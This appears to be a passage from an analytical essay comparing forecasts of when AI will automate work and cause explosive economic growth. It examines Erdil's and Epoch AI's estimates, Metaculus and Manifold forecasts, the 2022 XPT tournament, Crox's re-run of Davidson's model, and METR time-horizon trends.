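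Erdil's main technical doubt was about whether AI could transfer what it had learned to very different situations. GPT-4 could do many impressive things but reportedly couldn't play tic-tac-toe properly, and he expected similar odd failures when companies tried to replace workers with AI. He said he would move substantially towards Cotra's dates if an AI trained on other kinds of video game became decent at its first shooting game within an hour.

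Kokotajlo asked why the remaining engineering should take 30 years after 2030, rather than 3 or 300. Erdil answered that his median expressed the odds at which he would bet, and that he couldn't easily justify it further. He also saw a one in three chance that the wait would be longer than 75 years. These answers give an opponent little to test.

Erdil expected growth to follow capability fairly soon. He thought even perfect digital copies of a productive person would take a few years, perhaps a decade, to transform the economy, because people wouldn't use them immediately. He saw a less than even chance that regulation, poor coordination or a shortage of capital would keep growth from rising tenfold.

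### Thirty years, then twenty

By March 2025, Erdil's median for automating remote work had fallen to 30 years. In a comment on the dialogue, he singled out revenue as a reason. He had expected a leading AI company to earn $30 billion to $100 billion a year after about a decade, but he now found OpenAI's forecast of $100 billion by 2029 plausible. AI had also improved at mathematics about twice as fast as he expected. He had guessed that it might win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad within five years, and it got a perfect score in less than three.

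Barnett asked why Erdil didn't move all the way to an earlier date, since his updates kept going in the same direction. Erdil replied that planning and common sense had improved much more slowly than mathematics, and that they matter more to the economy. He cited Moravec's paradox, the observation that things people find easy can be hard for machines. Evolution has refined skills that nearly everybody has, such as handling objects, but has done little for chess. Chess programs needed about 100,000 times more effective computation to improve from the level of a decent club player to that of a world champion, although the two players' brains are about the same size.

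Erdil's example of a lagging skill came from a Pokémon game, in which Anthropic's model Claude needed about 72 hours to get out of one cave despite having read the walkthroughs. By August 2026, AI could finish a whole Pokémon game in about 50 hours. This is progress on that kind of skill, though only in a game.

In April, Erdil's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025) gave a median of about 20 years until full automation, with a 30 percent chance of it within ten. He did not explain why the median was ten years earlier than in March. A weaker definition is unlikely to be the reason, because he estimated the date from revenue, which depends on businesses using the AI.

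Erdil estimated that remote workers worldwide earn about $20 trillion a year in wages. Nvidia's revenue would reach that amount in seven or eight years if it kept growing at its long-run exponential rate. But its recent growth had been closer to linear, and the revenue growth of internet companies had slowed sharply after the dotcom boom. Erdil therefore preferred a projection in which the growth rate falls by about 30 percent each time revenue doubles. He argued that the exact percentage didn't matter, because with any slowdown revenue would take decades to reach $20 trillion.

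That is too strong. Going from $100 billion a year to $20 trillion takes about 7.6 doublings. If the first takes one year, the total is:

| Fall in growth rate per doubling | Years to reach $20 trillion |
|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| 10 percent | 11 |
| 20 percent | 18 |
| 30 percent | 34 |

A mild slowdown adds only a few years, so the size of the slowdown is most of the argument.

Erdil also arrived at 20 years by estimating how much computing power AI would need. AI needs more computation as it takes on longer and messier tasks, so he assumed that replacing remote workers would take at least as much computing power as their brains have. At the end of 2024, Nvidia's data-centre chips had the computing power of about 4 million brains. If prices kept falling at their present rate and the world spent $10 trillion a year on chips, the chips would have more computing power than all human brains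 within 20 years.

He gave only a 10 percent chance that, at some point in the next decade, algorithms would improve ten times faster for several months without a large increase in chips. METR's 2026 findings at Anthropic are some evidence against his scepticism, but Cotra estimates from them an acceleration of 2 to 3 times.

Almost all of the change in Erdil's forecast is in when he expects AI capability to arrive. In March 2025 he expected 5 percent growth about five years after the automation of remote work, a lag within the range he had suggested in 2023.

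### Ten percent growth by 2035

Others at Epoch AI expect the change sooner. In September 2025, director Jaime Sevilla and head of data Yafah Edelman extended current trends to 2040 on the organization's podcast, *Epoch After Hours*.

| Forecaster | Capability date | Growth date |
|---|---|---|
| Barnett, 2022 | Not given separately | 2047 |
| Barnett, 2023 | Not given separately | 2045, by the three-part test |
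| Barnett, March 2025 | 2035 to 2040, or sooner | 30 percent: about 2045 or later |
| Erdil, 2023 | About 2063 | A few years to a decade after capability |
| Erdil, March 2025 | About 2055 | 5 percent: about 2060 |
| Erdil, April 2025 | About 2045 | Not given |
| Sevilla and Edelman | 2034 or 2035, for cognitive tasks | 10 percent: about 2035; 30 percent: probably after robots |

In Sevilla and Edelman's scenario, AI companies earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year by 2030, and American economic growth may rise from 2 percent to 4 percent. By about 2035, AI can do every cognitive task as cheaply as a person, and growth reaches 10 percent. Robots arrive in large numbers about three years later, and neither speaker trusts their forecasts beyond that point.

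The 10 percent figure is based on an estimate that 30 percent of American working time goes to tasks people could do remotely. One speaker thought that automating these tasks over a decade might raise growth to 10 percent a year, but not to 30. According to a rule of thumb from the same conversation, automating 1 percent of tasks in a year adds a percentage point to growth. By that rule, automating 30 percent of tasks evenly over ten years gives only about 5 percent growth. Reaching 10 percent would require a surge in automation near the end of the decade, or a boost from faster research. Edelman thought this boost could be large, because AI might run a huge number of experiments at once and design cheaper robots.

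Edelman disagreed with GATE mainly about investment. GATE assumes a planner who knows the future, whereas Edelman assumed that the world invests about ten times what AI currently earns, and that each further tenfold expansion takes a year longer than the last. Full automation still comes between 2035 and 2040, about the same time as in GATE. But very fast growth comes in the late 2030s instead of 2027, mostly because investors are more cautious and physical work needs robots.

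Sevilla and Edelman called the path "modal" because they chose the next step that seemed most likely at each stage, but they thought the exact story was very unlikely. One of them said his median was substantially later, perhaps by a decade, because he could see more ways for progress to slow down than to speed up. On that view, 10 percent growth is more likely to arrive around 2045 than 2035.

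## What forecasting platforms have said about world growth

Barnett, Erdil and Edelman explain how they reached their dates, but users of forecasting platforms mostly give only a number. Finding out why a platform's forecast moved therefore requires comparing the answers to several related questions.

On Metaculus, users enter a probability or a range of dates, and the site publishes a community prediction, roughly the median of their forecasts with more weight on recent ones. Manifold users trade with play money, and a market's price gives the probability they collectively assign to the outcome.

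Metaculus questions about world growth have had few forecasters. By October 2026, most had fewer than 120 and several had fewer than 40, while about 1,900 users had forecast when the first general AI system would appear.

### Metaculus from 2024 to 2026

Metaculus users forecast when world GDP will "first exceed 130% of its highest level from any previous year", the question closest to Davidson's definition of explosive growth. In September 2024 the median forecast was March 2051, and in July 2025 it was October 2050. It then moved later. In October 2025 it was January 2055, and in February 2026 it was October 2059, according to a copy of the site kept by Longterm Wiki, an online reference work.

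The table lists this question with seven related ones. Each figure is from a single day, with the number of forecasters in brackets where Metaculus displayed it.

| Question | Late 2024 | June–July 2025 | Sept.–Nov. 2025 | Feb. 2026 | June–Oct. 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output first exceeds 130 percent of its past peak | Mar. 2051 | Oct. 2050 | Jan. 2055 (114) | Oct. 2059 (114) | – |
| Transformative AI arrives | – | June 2037 (155) | Dec. 2040 (162), then May 2042 (163) | May 2040 (169) | June 2039 (174) |
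| 30 percent growth within 15 years of human-level AI | 57% (165), then 59% (166) | – | 58% (174) | – | – |
| Years from AGI to 25 percent growth | 3.4 | 4.2 | 3.4 (65) | 4.1 (66) | 5.1 (67), then 3.4 (69) |
| Output doubles within four years, before 2050 | 34% (91) | – | 43% (92) | – | 40% (94) |
| Ten-year average growth passes 6 percent | – | Dec. 2052 (36) | – | – | Jan. 2053 (37) |
| Average growth five years after AGI | – | 9.4% (32), then 7.6% (33) | – | – | 6.0% (35), then 7.4% (35) |
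| Fastest year of growth this century | – | – | 11.2% (51) | – | 11.3% (52) |

The median moved almost five years, from January 2055 to October 2059, but users' opinions changed less than the dates suggest. In February 2026, users gave a 25 percent chance that output would pass the 130 percent mark by August 2038 and a 50 percent chance by October 2059. If they spread the probability evenly between those dates, they gave about a 44 percent chance by January 2055, six points less than the 50 percent they had given in October.

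### A date for transformative AI and a date for growth

Metaculus users expect transformative AI well before explosive growth, although many authors define transformative AI in terms of such growth. In July 2025 the median forecast for Metaculus' *When will we have transformative AI?* (2023) was June 2037, 13 years before the median for 30 percent growth. By February 2026 the gap had widened to 19 years.

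Barnett and another user wrote the question in November 2023, six months after Barnett published the test with three conditions. They probably used that test or something close to it. If so, a jump in output, a 30 percent jump in energy use, or a collapse in the human population would each count.

Those extra conditions are unlikely to bring the date forward by 19 years, though. The February growth forecast implies about a 27 percent chance that output will have jumped by May 2040, while the transformative AI forecast reaches 50 percent by then. A forecaster who held both views would have to believe there is about a 23 percent chance that, by 2040, energy use will have surged or most people will have died, but output will not have jumped.

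Judging by other forecasts on the site, mass death is an unlikely explanation. In October 2026, Metaculus users gave a 1 percent chance that humans would be extinct five years after AGI, and their median forecast for the number of people alive then was 8.79 billion. It also seems unlikely that energy use would surge without a surge in output, because world energy use usually grows more slowly than output.

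Much of the gap probably comes from differences between the two groups of forecasters. People who choose to forecast transformative AI may expect more from AI than people who choose to forecast GDP. Some may also answer the question's title rather than its resolution criteria, and give the year they expect very capable AI.

The forecast dates for transformative AI and for 30 percent growth have not moved together. In October 2025, the page for a separate growth question, *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles* (Kiely, 2020), listed the transformative AI date as May 2042. Over the next four months, that date moved two years earlier, while the date for 30 percent growth moved nearly five years later.

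### The chance that growth follows

Since January 2020, Metaculus users have been able to forecast whether human-level AI, if it is developed, will be followed by explosive growth within 15 years. Their forecast has barely moved in recent years. They put the chance at 57 percent in September 2024, 59 percent that December, and 58 percent in October 2025.

This conditional forecast explains most of the gap between the site's dates for AGI and for growth. In February 2026 the median date for AGI was April 2033, according to Longterm Wiki. That was 26 years before the median date for 30 percent growth, yet users expected only about four years between AGI and 25 percent growth.

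Both can be right, just as the gap between Barnett's two medians is longer than the lag he expects. At 58 percent, the median growth date comes only when the chance that AI has arrived, early enough for the economy to respond, reaches:

0.50 / 0.58 = 86 percent

The median growth date therefore depends on the late tail of the AI forecast, where each extra year adds little probability. Most of the 26-year gap comes from doubt about whether growth will happen at all, and only a few years come from a lag.

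By the same arithmetic, a slight change in forecasters' view of the economics can move the growth date further than bringing their AGI date forward by several years. If the conditional chance fell from 58 to 54 percent, the chance of AI would have to reach 93 percent instead of 86, which could take decades longer. If the conditional chance fell below 50 percent, and growth came within 15 years of AI or not at all, there would be no median date.

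Because the conditional forecast stayed flat, a changed view of the economics is unlikely to explain the changes in the growth dates up to October 2025. The remaining explanations are a change in when forecasters expected AI to arrive, a change in the lag they expected, or a change in who was forecasting. Between September 2024 and October 2025, the date for 30 percent growth moved almost four years later, but the chance that output would double within four years before 2050 rose from 34 to 43 percent. News about AI is unlikely to explain these opposite movements. Changes in who had forecast recently are a more likely cause.

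A steady forecast is also weak evidence that opinions stayed the same. Only nine people joined the conditional question over those 13 months, and a probability entered in 2020 and never updated still counts, though less than a recent one. Users also disagree widely. In December 2024 the midpoint of their answers was 59 percent, but the middle half ran from 25 to 75 percent.

The median forecast for AGI moved from April 2033 in February 2026 to November 2030 in October, but the growth forecasts hardly changed. In June 2026 the median date for ten-year average growth above 6 percent was one month later than a year earlier, and the forecast for growth in the century's fastest year stayed near 11 percent. Perhaps most of the 1,900 people forecasting AGI never looked at the growth questions, which had 37 and 52 forecasters. That is a simpler explanation than users believing that an earlier AGI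 makes little difference to growth, though they might.

### Forecasts that contradict one another

Some of these forecasts contradict each other. The Metaculus question *What will the maximum world real GDP growth in percentage points be* covers the highest growth in any single year of the 21st century. In August 2026 the median forecast was 11.3 percent, and the middle half of the forecast ran from 7.21 to 28.9 percent. Metaculus users therefore saw less than a 25 percent chance that growth would reach 30 percent in any year before 2101.

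If output passes 130 percent of its previous peak in a given year, it must have grown by more than 30 percent that year. Users who gave even odds of such a year by October 2059 should therefore have given a median of at least 30 percent for growth in the fastest year. If they also spread the probability after that date evenly, they gave such a year a chance of more than 60 percent by the end of the century. The difference in definitions cannot explain the conflict, because the 130 percent test is harder to meet.

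Metaculus also has two forecasts for the event that will settle Barnett's bet with Caplan. In December 2024, the 37 forecasters on the question about the bet gave about a 16 percent chance that output would pass the bet's threshold by January 2043. The October 2025 forecast of the year this will happen implies about a 34 percent chance by the same date. Caplan's scepticism may have attracted other sceptics to the question about the bet, or users may think differently when they enter one probability instead of a whole curve.

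The forecasts for the period just after AGI can be reconciled. In October 2026 the median forecast for average growth five years after AGI was 7.41 percent, yet forecasters also thought a year of 30 percent growth more likely than not. If the average covers those five years, one year of 30 percent growth and four of 3 percent would give 7.9 percent. The 30 percent year could also come later, since the conditional question allows 15 years.

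The forecast of the lag between AGI and explosive growth is less consistent with the forecast for average growth. In July 2026, Metaculus users gave a median of 3.35 years between AGI and the first year of 25 percent growth. Three years of 3 percent growth followed by two of 25 percent would average 11.3 percent a year, but in October 2025 forecasters gave only about a 25 percent chance that average growth would exceed 11.6 percent. The lag question may attract people who take explosive growth for granted. In October 2025, its forecasters gave a 75 percent chance that 25 percent growth would arrive within 13.7 years of AGI, while the conditional forecast for 30 percent growth within 15 years was 58 percent.

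The lower quartile of the lag forecast was minus 1.59 years in October 2025, so users gave a 25 percent chance that output would surge more than a year and a half before AGI. That is surprisingly high for an outcome that growth modellers rarely discuss, although several specialised systems might together cause such a surge, as Cotra once suggested.

Users also disagree about the path of growth. In June 2025 the median date for a ten-year average above 6 percent was December 2052, and a month later the median date for a single year of 30 percent growth was October 2050. These dates would be close together if growth jumped from ordinary to explosive with little in between, because one year of 30 percent growth and nine of 3 percent average about 5.4 percent. The users who expect the fastest year to reach 11 percent expect growth to accelerate more gradually.

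Two other questions are about how abrupt the change would be. In October 2025 users gave a 57 percent chance that world output would complete a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling, which is Christiano's test for a slow transition. On a similar question, 45 users gave a 61 percent chance to an eight-year doubling before a two-year one, according to Metaculus' *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling* (2022). The 57 percent is higher than the 43 percent for any four-year doubling before 2050. If both questions have the same deadline, those two forecasts are consistent only if Metaculus cancels the slow-transition question when neither a four-year nor a one-year doubling happens.

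Some of the forecasts do agree with each other. The October 2025 forecast of when annual world growth will reach 30 percent implies a chance of about 43 percent that it happens by 2050, the same as the chance that output doubles within four years by then. The events differ, since one year of 30 percent growth would not double output and four years of 20 percent growth would, but in most accounts of an AI boom they happen at around the same time.

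The Metaculus question *What will real Gross World Product be in 2047* (2020) gives a similar picture. Metaculus opened it nine days after the date on Roodman's paper and chose 2047, Roodman's median year for infinite output. In February 2025 the median forecast was $348 trillion in 2020 dollars, and the middle half ran from $191 trillion to $1,115 trillion. Reaching the median from roughly $85 trillion in 2020 would take growth of 5.4 percent a year. Growth of 3 percent a year would lead to about the lower quartile, so users thought growth faster than today's was likely. They gave a 5.4 percent probability to output above $100,000 trillion. By June 2026 the median had fallen to $311 trillion, which would take growth of 4.9 percent a year.

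Near-term forecasts are more ordinary. On the Metaculus question *What will the world real GDP growth rate be in 2030?* (Barnett, 2020), the median forecast from 36 users was 3.79 percent in November 2025. By June 2026 it was 4.39 percent, with the same number of forecasters. That is a noticeable rise for a question that will resolve by 2031, although the upper quartile was still only 6 percent.

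### Small crowds and distant deadlines

One or two people can move several of these medians. In Metaculus' *Before the first year in which GWP growth exceeds 30%*, users forecast how much computation the largest AI training run will use before explosive growth begins. In February 2026, the median of seven people's forecasts was 3.7 × 10^29 operations. In June, with an eighth person, it was 5.5 × 10^30, about 15 times higher. The median forecast for the lag between AGI and 25 percent growth fell from 5.05 years to 3.35 between June and July 2026, as the number of forecasters rose from 67 to 69.

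The median forecast for Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be the world’s real average annual* (2024) was 9.45 percent in June 2025, with 32 forecasters, and 7.64 percent in July, with 33. The forecast date for transformative AI moved from December 2040 to May 2042 within weeks in the autumn of 2025, also with one more forecaster. Existing users may have revised their answers at the same time, and it is impossible to tell from the counts how much of each change was due to the new forecaster. An apparent trend across a few single-day readings can easily result from changes in who visited the site.

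Forecasters also have to wait a long time to be rewarded for accuracy. Metaculus expects to resolve the transformative AI question by 2100 and the 6 percent growth question by 2170, and users put a 20.2 percent chance on a date after 2170 for the growth question. Someone who carefully works out that explosive growth will come in 2055 must wait three decades to learn whether they were right, and has little reason to return to the question every month in the meantime. It is much easier to hold forecasters to account for predictions of next year's benchmark scores.

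### Manifold's prices

Traders on Manifold can profit before a question resolves by selling to somebody else, which in principle helps with long waits. Manifold offers *Will the world economy grow by more than 30%* with several deadlines, and the prices in mid-2025 were:

| Deadline for a 30 percent year | Price | Date of price | Traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2027 | 3 percent | July 2025 | 19 |
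| Before 2035 | 25 percent | May 2025 | 44 |
| Before 2043 | 45 percent | July 2025 | 30 |

The platforms disagree less than the earlier comparison over Caplan's bet suggests. In October 2025, the Metaculus forecast of when growth would reach 30 percent gave a 25 percent chance by December 2035, almost the same as Manifold's market for 2035. For 2043, that forecast implied 34 percent, which is closer to Manifold's 45 percent than to the 16 percent from Metaculus' question on the bet, so the choice of question can matter as much as the choice of platform.

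Manifold's prices for extreme events are harder to take seriously. In April 2025, traders in *Will the world economy grow by more than 10000%* gave a 3 percent chance to growth of more than 10,000 percent, or over a hundredfold, in a single year before 2027. Three months later, the market for ordinary explosive growth before 2027 was also at 3 percent, although that event is far more likely.

Markets with deadlines before 2035 were priced at 14 percent for 10,000 percent growth and 25 percent for 30 percent growth. Together, these prices imply that if growth passes 30 percent in that period, it will more likely than not pass 10,000 percent too. One commenter objected that nobody could increase the supply of raw materials a hundredfold.

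Prices in play-money markets like these are likely to stay too high when the true chance is tiny, because traders gain little by correcting them. Betting against the event at 3 percent means risking 97 units to win 3, and waiting until 2027 to collect. The market for growth of 10,000 percent before 2100 stood at 35 percent. Betting 65 units against it would return 100 after 75 years, a gain of about 0.6 percent a year, unless another trader bought the position sooner.

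By February 2026, traders in a related Manifold market saw a 58 percent chance that world growth would exceed 21 percent in at least one year before the end of the century. That threshold is lower and the deadline much later than in the mid-2025 markets, so the higher probability does not mean that traders had become more confident.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was meant to get more careful answers to long-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, ran it from June to October 2022, according to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Its 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people who had forecast accurately in earlier short-range tournaments.

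Participants worked through four stages over the four months. They discussed the questions in teams, and each team wrote a summary of its main arguments. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. For questions that can't be checked for decades, they also rewarded participants for predicting how other forecasters would answer. This avoids the wait but might encourage people to stay near the expected consensus.

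The growth question was whether world GDP in some year by 2100 would exceed 115 percent of its highest level in any earlier full year. That 15 percent rise is half the jump in Barnett's bet, so the question should have produced higher probabilities than the Metaculus questions. Rose Hadshar and the institute report the answers in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, along with answers from a survey that participants took between November 2022 and February 2023. Numbers of respondents are in brackets.

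| Group | Tournament, by 2100 | Survey, by 2100 | Survey, by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.75% | 3% (78) | 3.8% (78) |
| All experts | 19% | 10% (58) | 16% (58) |
| AI experts | 25% (5) | 5% (23) | 15% (23) |

The AI experts' estimate fell from 25 percent in the tournament to 5 percent in the survey within months, just as ChatGPT came out. The experts may not have changed their minds, because only five of them answered in the tournament, while 23 answered the survey. The survey also offered no reward for accuracy and no discussion with other participants, so the lower figure is not clearly the better one.

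All three groups in the survey gave a higher chance of 15 percent growth by 2070 than by 2100, which is inconsistent, because anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. The wording probably explains this. For 2070, the organisers introduced the event as "transformative AI" and then defined it by the 115 percent rule. For 2100, they described only the rise in GDP. The AI experts gave a probability three times as high when the question used the term. If Metaculus users respond to the term in the same way, that would help explain why they expect "transformative AI" so long before 30 percent growth.

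The groups in the survey seem to have disagreed more about whether AGI would lead to explosive growth than about whether it would arrive. AGI here means AI that could cheaply do all human work or change the world as profoundly. Superforecasters gave it a 13 percent chance by 2070, and AI experts gave it 20 percent. Dividing each group's growth forecast by its AGI forecast suggests that, if AGI arrives, the chance of explosive growth is 29 percent for superforecasters, 58 percent for Metaculus users and 75 percent for AI experts. These results are approximate because the forecasts are medians.

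The gap between forecasts of AGI and forecasts of growth was much wider when AGI was defined more weakly. In the tournament, superforecasters gave a 75 percent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2100, and an under 3 percent chance of 15 percent growth. Hadshar and the institute also put the superforecasters' estimates of computing costs, research budgets and algorithms into Cotra's model, which gave about a 35 percent chance that someone could afford to train transformative AI by 2070. That was nine times the superforecasters' own survey answer. The superforecasters may have rejected Cotra's estimate of the computation required, or doubted that such a system would be enough to produce that much growth.

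The superforecasters' low numbers should carry less weight on AI than on most subjects. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 percent to the results that AI achieved on four tests, while domain experts had given 24.6 percent. For gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, superforecasters had given 2.3 percent and domain experts 8.6 percent. Across all subjects, however, the two groups were about equally accurate.

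Both groups, however, overestimated progress in technologies that depend on building physical equipment. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. One could infer from these errors that AI will arrive sooner than the participants thought and that factories will take longer. The institute found no relation between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about long-run risks, so these early scores are little help in choosing between a 2.75 percent and a 25 percent chance of explosive growth.

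## How much measured AI progress moved the dates

Putting new AI measurements into an old model without changing its economic assumptions can show how much news about AI moves a forecast. John Crox did this with Davidson's model in 2025, according to Astral Codex Ten. With its original settings, the model predicted that AI would be able to do all of the economy's work by about 2040.

Crox changed two inputs. Epoch AI's data showed effective compute growing much faster than Davidson had assumed. Crox also judged that the best AI systems of 2024 could already do a small share of AI research, which implied that full automation needed far less training than Davidson thought. He tried each change alone and then both together:

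| Change to Davidson's model | Full economic automation |
|---|---|
| None | About 2040 |
| Faster growth of effective compute | Late 2034 |
| Higher estimate of what 2024 systems could do | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

These are capability dates, because the model counts what AI could readily do, whether or not businesses have adopted it. In Crox's central scenario, robots are still scarce after AI can do everything, and many people earn the most by moving and assembling things for AIs. Crox gives no date for explosive growth.

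### Why the two changes don't add up

Faster growth alone saves about five years, and the higher automation estimate alone saves eight. If the savings added up, full automation would arrive around the start of 2027, almost two years before the date the model gives. They overlap because a wait is a distance divided by a speed:

years to wait = factors of ten still needed / factors of ten gained per year

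Crox puts the best systems of 2024 at about 10^27 operations of effective compute. Davidson's requirement of 10^36 is nine factors of ten beyond that, while Crox's requirement of 2 × 10^32 is only 5.3 beyond it. Davidson's growth rate of 2.5 times a year gains 0.4 of a factor of ten each year, and Epoch's rate of 12 times gains 1.08. Without the feedback loops in Davidson's simulation, the waits would be:

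| Training required | Growing 2.5 times a year | Growing 12 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^36 | 23 years | 8 years |
| 2 × 10^32 | 13 years | 5 years |

Lowering the requirement shortens the wait by nine years at the slow rate but only about three at the fast rate. The two effects overlap less in the full simulation, because AI eventually speeds up its own development and shortens the longest waits.

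The overlap also makes it unclear how much each change moved the date. If faster growth is applied first, it accounts for five of the eleven years and the automation estimate for six. If the automation estimate is applied first, it accounts for eight and faster growth for three. Crox attributes about half of the change to Epoch's growth figures, which is more than their share in either order. Astral Codex Ten goes further and attributes the new date, around 2030, to Epoch's numbers, but with those numbers alone the model gives late 2034. The rest of the change depends on a judgement about what AI could do in 2024, for which the evidence is much weaker.

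### A rate borrowed from image classifiers

The largest error in the older inputs concerned algorithmic progress. Cotra based her 2020 estimate mainly on a paper by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six image-recognition models dating from 2012 to 2019 until each performed as well as AlexNet, the breakthrough model of 2012. The 2019 model needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, so the computation required had halved about every 16 months, a gain of 1.7 times a year.

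Cotra then slowed the rate, assuming that the compute needed would halve every 2 to 3.5 years, an improvement by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4 a year. She reasoned that researchers could aim directly at a narrow benchmark like AlexNet's, but couldn't aim at reducing the compute needed for transformative AI before it existed. A transformative model might also need separate advances in several areas, such as vision and language. Davidson's model used a similar rate, a factor of about 1.3 a year. Epoch's later estimate for leading AI systems is a factor of about 3 a year, a halving every seven or eight months.

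About two-thirds of the gap between 1.3 and 3, measured in factors of ten, comes from using image classifiers as a guide, and the rest comes from Cotra's decision to slow the rate further. Later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress can vary tenfold with the difficulty of the task. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task, and researchers had already made most of the simple improvements on it, while they were building the leading systems to do things that no earlier model could do.

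Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her model. Hobbhahn's faster rate is equivalent to 1.5 to 1.7 times a year, roughly what Hernandez and Brown had found. It closed only about a quarter of the gap.

The newer estimate may be wrong too. Some critics think Epoch's method fails to separate making existing models cheaper from making new ones better, and Crox assumes progress of only 1.5 times a year in the most cautious scenario. But some algorithms help large models more than small ones, so measurements on small models could understate progress.

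### Two sets of totals

According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7. Crox puts the expected factor at 2.5 and the actual factor at 12.

The newer totals nearly agree. The figure of 10.7 combines 3.6 times as much physical computing each year with algorithms that are 3 times better, while Crox uses about 4 times as much computing and the same rate for algorithms. (Astral Codex Ten therefore uses 3.6 twice, once for the total the older forecasts expected and once for recent growth in physical computing alone.)

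The older totals differ more. In Davidson's original settings, physical computing for the largest training run grows by a factor of about 1.9 a year, and the total is about 2.5 once algorithms and cheaper chips are included. If algorithms contribute a factor of 1.3, physical computing must grow by a factor of 2.8 a year to reach a total of 3.6. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much hardware the earlier forecasters expected. Crox's figure is easier to trace to Davidson's settings, but even that rate doesn't last, because Davidson limits training to a tenth of the world's AI chips and growth in physical computing falls to about 25 percent a year after 2029.

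For the 10,000-fold increase that takes Davidson's AI from 20 percent of tasks to all of them, the choice makes the following difference if growth is steady:

| Growth of effective compute per year | Years for a 10,000-fold increase |
|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 10.0 |
| 3.6 times | 7.2 |
| 10.7 times | 3.9 |
| 12 times | 3.7 |

Algorithms account for about three-quarters of the shortfall by Astral Codex Ten's figures, but only a little over half by Crox's. On either set of figures, correcting only the estimate for algorithms would have brought the forecasts much closer to Crox's.

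### How much could AI do in 2024?

Crox's other change starts from the guess that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate 2.5 percent of AI research work. In METR's tests that summer, the best models had done about as well as a fairly strong researcher given 30 minutes. By November, on a harder set of research engineering problems, they matched people given about four hours. Crox concluded that the share was between 1 and 10 percent and acknowledged that this estimate was hard to ground in data. As a rough check, Crox reasoned that automating 1 percent of a job that pays $500,000 a year should be worth about $400 a month, and that researchers would probably pay more than that for AI tools.

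Within this range, the exact percentage makes little difference. Starting from 1 percent instead of 2.5 percent would raise the requirement from 2 × 10^32 operations to 5 × 10^32, an increase that takes about four months at Epoch's growth rate. A much lower share, such as 0.25 percent, would matter more.

The most important assumption is that the gap in effective compute between AI that can do 1 percent of tasks and AI that can do all of them stays the same size. Davidson expected AI to reach 1 percent at 10^30 operations and 100 percent at a million times as many. Crox thinks AI had passed 1 percent by about 10^27 and keeps the gap the same, which also lowers the compute needed for 100 percent. But AI could have reached the easy tasks early while the hard ones stayed as hard as Davidson thought. The gap would then be wider, and progress on the first few percent would reveal little about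 when AI could do everything. Erdil's distinction between mathematics and common sense suggests this may be the case. It is also harder to infer anything about the whole economy from AI research, because people do that research on computers and it suits today's AI unusually well.

Crox's three scenarios vary both the gap and the pace, and they allow for companies running short of money, energy and chips:

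| Scenario | AI research automatable in 2024 | Gap from 1 to 100 percent | Growth of inputs | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 10 percent | 4.5 factors of ten | No slowdown | End of 2026 |
| Central | 2.5 percent | 6 factors of ten | Gradual slowdown | 2028 |
| Conservative | 1 percent | 8 factors of ten | Sharp slowdown | 2035 or 2036 |

The dates in the three scenarios average about 2030, which is the date people usually quote for the re-run. The aggressive scenario has little time left to come true, and AI in December 2026 is still far from able to do every job. The other two scenarios average about 2032.

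The central scenario has been more accurate. It projected that leading AI companies' revenue would grow threefold to tenfold in 2025, and the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew about five- to sevenfold, depending on which starting figure is right. It also projected that AI would add little to the overall pace of AI progress in 2026 and 2027, but AI seems to be adding more than projected.

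### Longer tasks and faster doublings

METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI model can complete with a 50% success rate, is the most widely used measure of the pace of AI progress. When Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) introduced the measure with colleagues at METR, the best models had a horizon of around 50 minutes, which had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

The trend has since become much steeper. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. This was faster than the old trend but slower than some had feared, and Greenblatt had thought an eight-hour horizon possible by then. After revising its tasks in January, METR (2026) still found a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period since 2019, because an average over so many years hides a recent acceleration.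 In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

| Period | Time to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9 times |
| 2025, to August | 135 days | 6.5 times |
| November 2026 report | 3.6 months | 10 times |

The best public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours. If horizons had kept doubling every seven months from March 2025, they would have reached only about six hours. Cotra's forecasts show how hard it is to revise by the right amount in response to this evidence. If METR's new tasks are comparable with the old ones, her January median of 24 hours for the end of 2026 was closer to the current 27 than her later guess of over 100.

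The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. METR estimates how long people take on each task from only a few attempts, and on some tasks nobody succeeded. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that this uncertainty changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent in every variation, while a systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. At the current pace, an error that large equals only about four months of progress. If METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, that bias could also change the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test for it.

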